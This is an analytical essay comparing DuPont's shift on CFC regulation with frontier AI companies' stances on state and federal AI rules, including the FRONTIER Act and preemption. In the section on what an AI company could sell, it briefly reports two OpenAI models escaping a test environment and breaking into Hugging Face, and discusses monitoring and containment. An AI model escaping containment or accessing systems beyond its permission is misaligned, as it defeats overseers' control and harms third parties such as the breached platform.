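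By 1986 the CFC business had become slightly more profitable and work on replacements had barely restarted, neither of which would have made DuPont keener on a treaty. But regulation had become much more likely. The prospect of selling replacements therefore seems to explain why DuPont could tolerate a rule and later accepted a full phase-out better than it explains when the company changed its position.

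### Where the profits went

DuPont expected the ban on CFCs to send customers to its replacements, but this did not happen in electronics. Manufacturers had cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, a solvent that was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. After the treaty, they switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. The environmental manager of one large electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that the firm had not waited for DuPont because "the writing was on the wall" and it preferred to move at its own pace.

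World consumption of the solvent CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, according to Falkner. He says the drop was fast because the solvent was a tiny part of the cost of a computer, and electronics firms were used to changing their processes quickly and did not depend on the chemical companies for much else. European makers of spray cans chose hydrocarbons, which cost less than HCFCs and do not harm ozone, and the CFC producers lost that business entirely.

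Refrigeration and air conditioning followed DuPont's plan more closely, because manufacturers in those industries had long relied on chemical companies for technical help. But Greenpeace persuaded a struggling East German manufacturer to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, and by 1996 such refrigerators had 90% of the German household market. American safety rules largely kept them out of the United States. A ban on a hazardous product creates demand for the cheapest permitted substitute, which may not be the one sold by the company that supported the ban.

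Congress took another part of the gain through a tax on windfall profits. When a government caps the supply of something people need, the price rises, and the companies still allowed to sell it collect the difference. DuPont held its CFC prices down at first, apparently to keep customers for the replacements, but Congress did not rely on such restraint. Maxwell and Briscoe place the tax in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, although the text of *Section 4681* of the tax code dates it to 19 December 1989. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), the tax was $1.37 a pound in 1990 and 1991, about twice the price of the product.

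By 1993 the base tax rate was $3.35 a pound, and it rose by a dollar a year through 1995. In *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, an analysis for the Internal Revenue Service, Boroshok says the tax captured revenue that would otherwise have gone to the producers. The government collected $757 million in 1993 and $515 million in 1995, as sales of the taxed chemicals fell.

Maxwell and Briscoe count the tax among the measures that hurt DuPont. It did take DuPont's profit on CFCs, but it also helped the company sell the replacements, because making CFCs several times more expensive closed much of the price gap. Congress also limited HCFCs, which were among the chemicals DuPont was counting on. A company that supports a rule for the sake of a later product risks having legislators restrict that product too.

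### What could an AI company sell instead?

To be in DuPont's position, an AI company would need a less dangerous product that does the same job, that few competitors could make, and that customers wouldn't pay for until a rule took the dangerous product off the market. Making a less dangerous product that does the same job is already difficult. HFCs showed that a refrigerant can work without chlorine, the source of the danger in CFCs, but the danger in a general AI model often comes from the same ability that customers are paying for. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank's engineers can find the same flaw for a thief.

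**Safeguards and restricted versions.** A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block them, and give the unrestricted version only to customers it has vetted. This is the closest thing to a replacement, since most people never need the abilities it withholds, but the unrestricted model still exists inside the company. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that this happened before the models were on sale. Restricting what the public can do with a model would not have prevented it.

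AI companies' safeguards are only weakly proprietary, because rivals of similar size can build their own. Users can, however, strip the safeguards out of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A rule requiring safeguards that no user could remove would therefore take these cheaper competitors off the market. That is the closest AI comes to the economics of the CFC ban, but there is no sign that customers would pay five times as much for a model that refuses more, and some would pay less.

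Alignment methods train a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. They change the product itself, so they have some claim to be a replacement. But companies do not need a rule to sell an aligned model, because a model that does what people ask is a better product. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their main early techniques, which other developers now use. A company can still profit from a method it has published, however. DuPont published its findings and still expected to profit from knowing how to manufacture the replacement chemicals. An AI company might likewise publish a method that only a few others could afford to apply well.

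Monitoring means watching a model's behaviour for signs of trouble, including during training and testing. It is used alongside the dangerous model and does not replace it. A rule requiring monitoring would create demand for it, and in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require it during development. But a frontier developer would struggle to sell monitoring to its rivals, who would have to let it watch their unreleased models. They would be more likely to build their own systems or buy them from a company that does not compete with them.

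A test can show that a model is dangerous, but it does not change the model. A rule requiring independent assessment, which OpenAI supported in its September 2026 statement, would create a market for assessors. OpenAI could not credibly assess its own models, and its competitors would not want it to assess theirs. The CFC producers cooperated on testing. In late 1987 and early 1988 they set up two joint programmes to test the replacements for toxicity and environmental effects, and thirteen companies were among the founding members. They then competed fiercely to sell the chemicals that passed. It would be sensible for AI companies to agree on common tests, but that would not be evidence that they have a replacement to sell.

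**Security.** Protecting a model from theft and keeping it inside its test environment also accompany the dangerous product rather than replacing it. Many suppliers sell ordinary commercial versions of most security tools, so a rule would mainly enlarge the market for those suppliers. A possible exception is a frontier model that is good at finding flaws, because it can also help customers defend themselves, and demand for that service grows as attacks become more capable. But the company would then earn money because dangerous models are in circulation, which is nearly the reverse of DuPont's position, and it would not need a rule to do so.

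Most of these measures are costs to the company that adopts them. OpenAI said that stronger security for testing and training its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. These measures lower R in the inequality, and no large new stream of revenue raises it again. On the commercial view, frontier AI companies are therefore unlikely to support costly rules without some other pressure. The prediction would change if, for example, one company developed a way to prove that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack, and its rivals could not copy the method. If that company then asked for a law requiring such proof, its position would closely resemble DuPont's.

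Even then, customers who could no longer use an unsafe general model might do as the electronics firms did and turn to an alternative, such as a small specialised model or ordinary software, without ever buying the company's proven model.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company with nothing new to sell can also profit from a rule if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Lyon's article in Regulation gives an example from the American coal industry in the late 1970s. Western coal contained little sulfur, so power stations that burned it polluted less. Eastern producers of high-sulfur coal joined with environmentalists to win a law requiring smoke-cleaning equipment on all new coal plants, whatever coal they burned. Western coal lost much of its advantage, and the eastern producers did not have to clean up their product.

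Lyon sees DuPont's phase-out as a subtler version of this strategy. In his account, DuPont showed regulators that the change was affordable by volunteering to stop making CFCs, and they could then impose it on everyone. He thinks this kind of signal may persuade politicians more than lobbying does, because the company has taken on the cost itself.

Critics accuse AI companies of seeking rules that would hold back smaller competitors more often than they accuse them of having a replacement to sell. Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules OpenAI wanted in California could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, because newer developers would need more staff, technology and internal committees, which would slow them down. Kimura's company might well gain customers from such rules, which makes his criticism a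 little more persuasive. He also said that the rules might be needed anyway. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes OpenAI moving closer to Anthropic's support for tighter regulation, and reports that critics close to the White House accused the companies of seeking rules that would protect their dominance and burden smaller competitors.

The companies reply that the rules should spare smaller developers. OpenAI said in September that a national framework should apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and that nobody should use it to restrict open models. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, requires published safety plans only from developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom had also asked California to exempt small developers.

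A hypothetical example shows how much such a threshold matters. Suppose that complying with a rule costs any developer $50 million a year. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but all of it for a company that takes in $50 million. Without a threshold, the small company closes and the large one may pick up its customers. If the rule covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing and no covered company pays more than 10% of its revenue. Kimura's argument depended on the rules eventually covering more companies than they do now.

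OpenAI wants the federal requirements to depend on what a model can do rather than on the size of its developer. If powerful models become cheaper to build, small companies will reach a capability threshold that only a few very large companies can reach today, and they will have to pay the full cost of complying. A revenue threshold avoids this, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model, the problem Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047. Legislators cannot solve both problems with one threshold.

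Thresholds also have no effect on competition among the largest companies. By August 2026 OpenAI had already begun to pay for stronger controls on its models. If California made similar controls compulsory, OpenAI's extra cost would be small, while a rival of the same size that had not yet built them would have to catch up. Anthropic was in a similar position with SB 53, because it had written its own safety plan long before the law required one. A company that means to keep spending on safety anyway can make more profit under a common rule than under no rule, even if it has no replacement to sell. The benefit disappears if the company would otherwise have cut that spending, because the rule prevents the saving. The gain is probably modest, because Google or Meta can afford the same controls and will not leave the market over them. A company could also ask for the same rule simply because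 it thinks the controls are necessary.

OpenAI's exemption for open models is hard to fit with a wish to sell a safer, more expensive product or to shut out cheaper competitors. A company with either motive should want open models covered before almost anything else. DuPont's replacements would have sold poorly if the Montreal Protocol had let one class of producer keep selling cheap CFCs to everyone. OpenAI may have offered the exemption because a bill without it had less chance of passing, or because it did not see open models as serious competition for its best customers. If they become serious competition and OpenAI still defends the exemption, the charge that it wants to shut out competitors will be much weaker. Critics will have better evidence for that charge than they have now if OpenAI asks Congress to remove the exemption.

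## The view that companies back common rules to escape uneven ones

DuPont came out for international limits on CFCs in September 1986. The main change since 1980 was that a strict American rule had become more likely. On the view that DuPont reversed its position to avoid uneven rules, a company that expects regulation at home will ask for the same regulation everywhere so that its competitors pay the same costs.

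### The market that European producers kept

DuPont had already seen how a rule in one country could hurt its business. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont and the other US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American aerosol ban. ICI and Atochem kept selling CFCs for spray cans in Europe, and production shifted away from the United States.

After 1978, nobody could sell CFCs for most American sprays. The ban hurt American producers more than European ones, so the Europeans could come out ahead without taking DuPont's American customers. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies made them near where they sold them, and American producers depended more on American buyers. Based on DuPont's 1985 market shares, sales in the United States accounted for about 15 of its 25 percentage points of the world market, or 60% of its CFC business.

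### A lawsuit and a deadline

In 1980 the EPA issued an endangerment finding for CFCs leaking from air conditioners, refrigerators and other products, officially concluding that they threatened public health or welfare. In *Clean Air Warrior*, an interview published by NRDC, the group's lawyer David Doniger says that the Clean Air Act obliged the agency to act on its finding, and that NRDC sued when the Reagan administration did nothing. In the settlement, he says, the EPA agreed to make a decision on domestic CFC production by 1986.

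The agency could have decided against new limits, but the ozone hole had made that hard to defend, and the industry now knew when to expect a decision. Doniger says the administration also understood that without a treaty American companies would be the only ones barred from using CFCs. He was on one side of the lawsuit and has reason to stress its importance, but his account fits what DuPont's Joe Steed and the Alliance's Kevin Fay believed in 1986, that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

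DuPont had dealt with other threats this way. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman in 1974, thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting every environmental law was counterproductive. In 1976 he had Richard Heckert, later chairman, work with Congress and the EPA on drafts of the Toxic Substances Control Act. Shapiro said afterwards that the law was "a lot better than it would have been" if the industry had simply fought it.

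The inequality shows why a rising threat matters so much. Rearranging R > pD + (1 − p)N gives

p > (N − R) / (N − D)

The numerator is what the common rule costs the firm, and the denominator is what the domestic rule costs it. In the invented example, the firm's profits are 100 under no rule, 85 under the common rule and 60 under the domestic one, so the ratio is 15/40, or 0.375. Suppose the firm put p, the chance of a domestic rule, at 0.1 in 1982 and 0.7 in 1986. Its expected profit from resisting would fall from 96 to 72. In 1982 it would reject any common rule that left it with less than 96, and in 1986 it would accept any that left it with more than 72. So as p rises, a company becomes more willing to support a common rule and will accept a stricter one.

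The gap between the rules also matters. If the domestic rule left a profit of 80 instead of 60, the firm would not switch until p passed 0.75. This is why DuPont cared about the treaty's terms for other producers. Maxwell and Briscoe report that its support depended on whether American officials could assure it that no provision would give European producers an advantage. The Europeans wanted a treaty that still let output grow.

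Doniger's memory of the negotiations fits this view badly. He remembers the chemical industry fighting the treaty with help from Donald Hodel, a member of Reagan's cabinet. Hodel wanted a "personal protection plan" instead, which NRDC described to reporters as hats and sunglasses. DuPont may not have been part of that effort, but many companies evidently still hoped for no rule at all.

DuPont's conduct in 1991 also fits this view poorly. Its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up its timetable, and President George H. W. Bush then announced that the United States would stop making CFCs by the end of 1995, five years before the treaty required it. A company whose main fear was a rule that bound only its home market would have argued against going first. Fear of uneven rules explains DuPont's position in 1986 well, but the replacements it had to sell by 1991 better explain why it supported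 a faster phaseout.

### State laws as the domestic threat

For AI companies, the threat of uneven rules comes from American states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier developers, and Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Connecticut and Colorado passed broader AI laws.

Colorado's AI Act did not last. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block it, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court order blocked enforcement three days after that. On 14 May, before any court had decided the suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped "many important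 safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In Utah the White House opposed a bill before it could become law. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, required public safety plans and incident reports from large developers. On 12 February 2026 the administration wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" and considered the bill "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The bill died in the state Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to reintroduce the bill.

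State AI laws are uneven in a different way from the aerosol ban. A state law generally applies to any developer that offers its models in the state, wherever its offices are, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all face California's rules. None of them can sell freely while a rival cannot, as ICI could. Differing state laws cost them money in duplicated paperwork and conflicting demands, but do not give one American company's market to another. Chinese developers that ignore state law would be a closer match for ICI, which is why OpenAI raised them in its 2025 letter to Newsom.

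In the inequality, D should therefore be closer to R for a frontier AI company than it was for DuPont, so the company should need a higher p before it prefers a costly common rule. The exception would be a state law that changed how a company trains its models. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so the strictest state's training rule would in effect apply everywhere.

### Asking Congress to remove the threat

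Technology companies were complaining about a "patchwork" of state laws well before ChatGPT. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, traces the complaint to California's 2020 privacy law in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). He says the bipartisan privacy talks in Congress would have set a federal standard in exchange for overriding state privacy laws, whereas the AI proposals of 2025 would have blocked the states entirely.

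The first of those proposals was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Senator Ted Cruz championed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip it from a budget bill. An attempt to attach a federal override to the annual defence bill also failed. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". The task force's first success was in Colorado.

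The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, but neither that nor an executive order can repeal a state law. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a framework that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens" and provide some protections for children and consumers. The framework also opposed any new federal body to regulate AI broadly. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's original act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

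DuPont and the AI industry therefore responded differently to a similar threat. DuPont accepted new limits on its product in the hope of avoiding worse ones at home. Much of the AI industry first backed a common rule that would have barred state AI laws and put little or nothing in their place. Part of the reason is that Congress can forbid a state to regulate, but no international body could have forbidden Congress to regulate CFCs. DuPont did ask in 1986 that further American rules be consistent with the treaty, and it might well have asked for preemption if anyone could have granted it.

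The companies also had different allies. In 1986 the threat came from the federal agency responsible for CFCs, whereas in 2026 the federal executive was fighting the states on the AI industry's side, and each success lowered p. DuPont had been able to stop preparing for CFC rules in the early 1980s because p was low then too.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress began to offer something in return for preemption in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced its safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In November Trahan proposed a revision without Obernolte's agreement. The versions below show how the terms changed.

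| Proposal | State laws it would override | New duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws, for ten years | none |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | laws specifically on how companies build models, for three years | published safety plans, audits every six months, incident reports within 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | published safety plans, yearly audits, incident reports, outside assessors for the largest companies, emergency orders |
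| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | only laws weaker than the federal one | the same areas, with wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build new models |

The June draft would have reached well beyond catastrophic risk. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists two California laws that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other concerns watermarks on AI-generated content. Neither seems to fall within the narrower July clause.

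The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the tiers of the July bill. The bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and give it access to internal records at any time. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

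The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The suspension would end after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way, so the companies would escape some uneven rules within the federal government as well as between the states.

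Section 9, the preemption provision, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas in the table. Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of what the provision is aimed at. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI, and protect children.

Industry support varied to some extent with the scope of the preemption clause. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, as supporters of the June draft. Both were willing to back audits in a bill that would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. On 28 July, after the sponsors had narrowed the preemption, Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a collection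 of praise for the new bill from researchers and policy groups. It quotes neither association, nor any AI developer.

That silence is weak evidence because Trahan's office chose whom to quote, and because the July bill had tougher audits as well as narrower preemption, so a company could have disliked either change.

### A Democratic Congress

The November 2026 elections changed the odds of both state and federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a Democratic majority of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

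More Democratic states probably mean more state AI laws, which raises p. The new House is also unlikely to pass a law that overrides those state laws. Before the election, Law360's *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* judged Democrats more open to targeted federal safeguards than to sweeping preemption. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of her revised bill that includes "floor preemption", a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones standing. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

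Even with a majority, the Democrats might not be able to pass a law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. They would need at least four Republicans, and President Trump could veto a bill that left strict state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Expectations were lower at a Washington panel on 1 December, where Fiefia and Butler doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). An industry representative on the panel expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

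AI companies are therefore more likely to face state laws than they were in 2025, and Washington is less likely to abolish those laws. This puts the companies closer to DuPont's situation in 1986 and, on this view, should make them more willing to accept a demanding federal rule.

### Matching laws and one rulebook

OpenAI has promoted another route to a common rule, which it calls "reverse federalism". States pass matching laws without waiting for Congress, and together these laws form a national standard. New York moved in that direction when Governor Hochul brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. If every state requires the same safety plan and the same incident report, a company can write each document once.

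Matching state laws raise D in the inequality, because state regulation hurts the firm less when it is uniform. If D rises from 60 to 80 in the invented example, the firm wants a federal law only when p passes 0.75. So a company needs Congress less when reverse federalism works well. But reverse federalism depends on no legislature adding a duty that the others lack, and states have nothing like the Montreal Protocol's import bans to make each other conform.

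The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants a national law instead. When Connecticut's legislature passed an AI bill, SB 5, the group asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, citing the risk of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. The association's president, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do so. He added that small businesses suffer most from inconsistent rules and may withdraw from some states.

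The conflict over age checks is a real problem, and a company cannot solve it by spending more. CCIA's headline estimate is less persuasive. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the association's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and measures a gain to the federal budget, not what state laws cost companies. He also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but those cover all kinds of AI, and Trahan's office named only three that closely resemble the FRONTIER Act.

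### If stricter state laws survive

If companies want a federal law mainly to escape uneven rules, their support should fall when that law allows stricter state laws. In the invented example with p at 0.5, resisting is worth 80 and a federal law that overrides the states is worth 85, so the firm supports it. If the federal law instead sets only a minimum, states may still pass stricter laws, which again leave a profit of 60. With q as the chance that they do, the federal law is worth 85 − 25q, and the firm supports it only if q is below 0.2.

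If the federal law doesn't make further state laws less likely, q equals p and the firm does worse with the floor than without it, because it pays for federal duties even where the states would have left it alone. At p = 0.5, the floor is worth 72.5 and resisting is worth 80. A floor is attractive only if it makes further state laws much less likely, or if the firm gains something else from it.

DuPont supported a treaty that set only minimum limits on CFCs, so any country could adopt stricter ones. It may have expected the treaty to satisfy Congress, and it also stood to gain from selling replacements for CFCs. AI companies have no comparable product, so a law that sets only minimum rules should appeal to them less. Such a law should trouble a company least if the company already meets the strictest state law, because state rules above the minimum would then add little to its costs.

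As of 2 December 2026, no frontier AI company appears to have said publicly whether it would support Trahan's floor. The nearest thing to a position is in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June. It says Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Even then, it says, the override should cover only the specific tasks Congress has taken on, and courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states. It adds that complying with federal law should not protect a company from liability under other state laws.

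Those are demanding conditions for preemption, but Anthropic is still willing to accept preemption in exchange for federal rules. In November it circulated a draft federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same areas as in the FRONTIER Act. The draft is private, so it is unclear whether a stricter state law in those areas would survive. Its emergency power is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, because the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model.

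Schruers, speaking from the industry side, said in December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is a harmonized national approach. A federal floor that few states exceed could fit that position. Butler told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. A floor that high would give states less reason to add to it, so q would fall, but it would also cost the companies more from the start. A company that wants only uniformity should accept that bargain if the extra cost is small. A company that refuses it and keeps asking for a weaker law that overrides the states wants less regulation as well as more consistent regulation.

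## The view that companies change position when harm is proven

DuPont's managers said that they gave up CFCs because the company had promised in 1975 to stop if the evidence went against the chemicals, and that in March 1988 it did. They did not cite foreign competitors or new products. If their explanation is right, an AI company will accept costly rules once somebody proves that its models do serious harm, and the threat of state laws will matter much less.

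### DuPont's promise

DuPont said in a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975 that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. A campaign group reprinted the text in a hostile account, *Du Pont*, and also quoted a trade magazine from about two weeks later, in which DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". If the quotation is accurate, DuPont did not expect to have to keep its promise.

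DuPont explained its argument for waiting in a 1986 statement. The theory predicted that ozone would decline slowly, and scientists were expected to have answers fairly soon, so the company thought it would learn the truth before any harm occurred. With other producers, it put $3 million to $5 million into academic research. The argument is sound if both assumptions hold, but neither did. After twelve years scientists still lacked answers, and the ozone hole had shown that ozone could decline rapidly.

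The pledge also left much to DuPont's discretion. It did not define reputable evidence, name anyone else to judge it, or set a deadline for ending production.

In DuPont's telling, its 1988 decision followed directly from the science. Mack McFarland was the only industry scientist on the Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had assembled to review the measurements. As soon as the panel published its findings, he and Joe Steed advised the head of the Freon division to curtail production. Dwight Bedsole, testifying for DuPont before Congress, said that nobody discussed the financial effects that week. Richard Heckert, the chairman, recalled that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act".

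Maxwell and Briscoe say that senior management accepted the advice and announced the phase-out in less than a week. It took nine days, from the panel's report on 15 March to the announcement on 24 March, which is still very quick for giving up a whole line of business.

### What scientists knew, and when

Heckert's claim is about timing, so the dates are a fair test of it.

| Date | State of the evidence | DuPont's position |
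|---|---|---|
| 1975 | chemists predict ozone loss; nobody has measured any | will stop if evidence shows a hazard |
| 1984 | predicted loss down to 2–4%, some time in the next century | further rules should wait for research |
| May 1985 | ozone hole reported; cause disputed | unchanged |
| September 1986 | models predict significant loss if emissions keep growing | supports a worldwide cap |
| March 1987 | first expedition's data point to chlorine | supports a cap but no cuts |
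| Autumn 1987 | aircraft find chlorine destroying ozone in the hole | accepts the treaty but sees no need for its cuts |
| 4 March 1988 | no new finding | refuses deep cuts |
| 15 March 1988 | measured loss over the northern hemisphere | announces a phase-out nine days later |

When DuPont changed its position in 1986, scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine or natural changes in air movement had caused the ozone hole. An expedition to Antarctica in August 1986 collected enough data to settle the question, according to Zurer's *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic* (May 1988). But many sceptics remained unconvinced until a much larger expedition flew two research aircraft on 25 missions over the continent in August and September 1987.

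The most convincing measurement was of chlorine monoxide. It forms when a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, so its presence shows that this reaction is happening. James Anderson and William Brune of Harvard found about 500 times as much of it inside the hole as at similar altitudes in middle latitudes. Within three weeks, ozone had dropped in exactly the region where chlorine monoxide was high. Some of the readings Zurer reproduces come from a flight on 16 September 1987, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

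Scientists could also now explain why the ozone loss was so fast. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and fairly inert chlorine compounds turn into reactive ones on the cloud particles. When the sun returns in spring, its light sets off the reactions that destroy ozone.

NASA set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986 to check a 1985 finding, based on satellite data, that ozone was falling by about 1% a year worldwide. More than 100 scientists took part. Watson, Albritton and colleagues concluded that the satellite's instrument had deteriorated and that the reported loss was much too large. But when they re-examined ground station records, they found that ozone between latitudes 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% from 1969 to 1986, after allowing for natural variation. The winter decline was 2.3% to 6.2%, while most models had predicted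 0.8% to 2.0%.

Watson and colleagues wrote that the northern losses "may be due wholly, or in part" to gases such as CFCs. They were more confident about Antarctica, where they said the weight of evidence strongly indicated that man-made chlorine was the cause. Wayne Evans, a Canadian atmospheric scientist, objected to the northern figures because the panel had corrected some stations' data after the fact and discarded data from others.

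The best proof that CFCs destroyed ozone came from Antarctica in the autumn of 1987, but DuPont kept opposing cuts for months afterwards. The finding it eventually acted on was weaker evidence that CFCs were the cause, but it showed that ozone was already thinning over places where many people lived.

### Which step the evidence explains

In June 1986 Steed and McFarland had no proof of harm, only a projection that depended on growth in CFC production, which was rising by several per cent a year with no end in sight. That February the Los Angeles Times (1986) had reported on a US study that projected a loss of as much as 60% of the ozone layer by the middle of the 21st century with growth of 4.5% a year, and a loss of 26% by 2075 with growth of 2.5%.

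DuPont said in its statement that the danger lay in sustained emissions of three to five times the current level. Production that grows by 4.5% a year triples in about 25 years and reaches five times its starting level in about 37. At 2.5% a year, it takes about 44 and 65 years to reach those levels. A cap prevents that growth, so DuPont could ask for one and still say that current emissions were safe.

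In the same statement DuPont said that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over twenty years. It therefore changed its policy while maintaining that nobody had detected global harm. In the 1970s it had argued that regulators should wait because the science was uncertain, but by 1986 it was arguing that governments should limit emissions because the science would stay uncertain for so long. If DuPont had followed Heckert's rule to act on evidence and not on speculation, it would have kept waiting.

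The company's account is more plausible if it doesn't require proof of harm. Glas, who ran the Freon division, said its position had evolved on the "best available scientific information", which can include a projection. Falkner likewise links the change in the mid-1980s to growing evidence against CFCs. The facts had changed by then, because production was growing again. But Steed was weighing the evidence while also expecting strict American rules, so the two influences cannot be separated.

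The evidence explains the second step much better. A cap made sense if only growth was dangerous, but by 1988 ozone was disappearing at existing levels of chlorine. Peter Usher of the UN Environment Programme told Zurer that the ozone hole was occurring with about 3 parts per billion of chlorine in the atmosphere, and that the Montreal Protocol would let this rise to 6 or 7. Repairing the hole would take a near-total ban. DuPont's scientists also found that the treaty would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century, even if countries made the cuts in five years instead of ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In both 1986 and 1988, DuPont asked for roughly what its scientists' latest estimate implied.

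Heckert's letter of 4 March 1988 is the main difficulty for this account. He told the senators that there was "no available measure of the contribution of CFCs to any observed ozone change", months after aircraft had measured chlorine monoxide inside the hole. McFarland sat on the panel whose findings came out eleven days later, so they can hardly have surprised him. Perhaps Heckert's staff wrote the letter without consulting McFarland, or perhaps the company preferred to say nothing until the findings were public. Either way, DuPont hesitated, though not for long once the northern figures were out.

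The panel's report also affected DuPont through politics, as company officials recognised that it would speed up regulation. Senator Max Baucus had scheduled hearings for the following week, and Congress was considering bills that went beyond the treaty. Malloy, DuPont's vice-president for external affairs, argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal first if DuPont did not act, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit. Bedsole may well have been right that nobody mentioned money that week, but the managers had reasons to hurry besides the state of the ozone layer.

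DuPont officials denied that the senators' letter reminding the company of its 1975 pledge had influenced them. The Los Angeles Times noted that on the day of the announcement they visited several senators to explain the new policy, but not Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

Governments acted before harm was proven. Pielke points out that Congress began work on CFCs within months of Molina and Rowland's paper, and that the science became more uncertain while legislators were acting. Both the American spray-can ban and the Montreal Protocol came before scientists agreed on the cause of any measured ozone loss. Proof then helped strengthen an existing rule, turning the Protocol's 50% cut into a phase-out.

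### Proof of harm from AI

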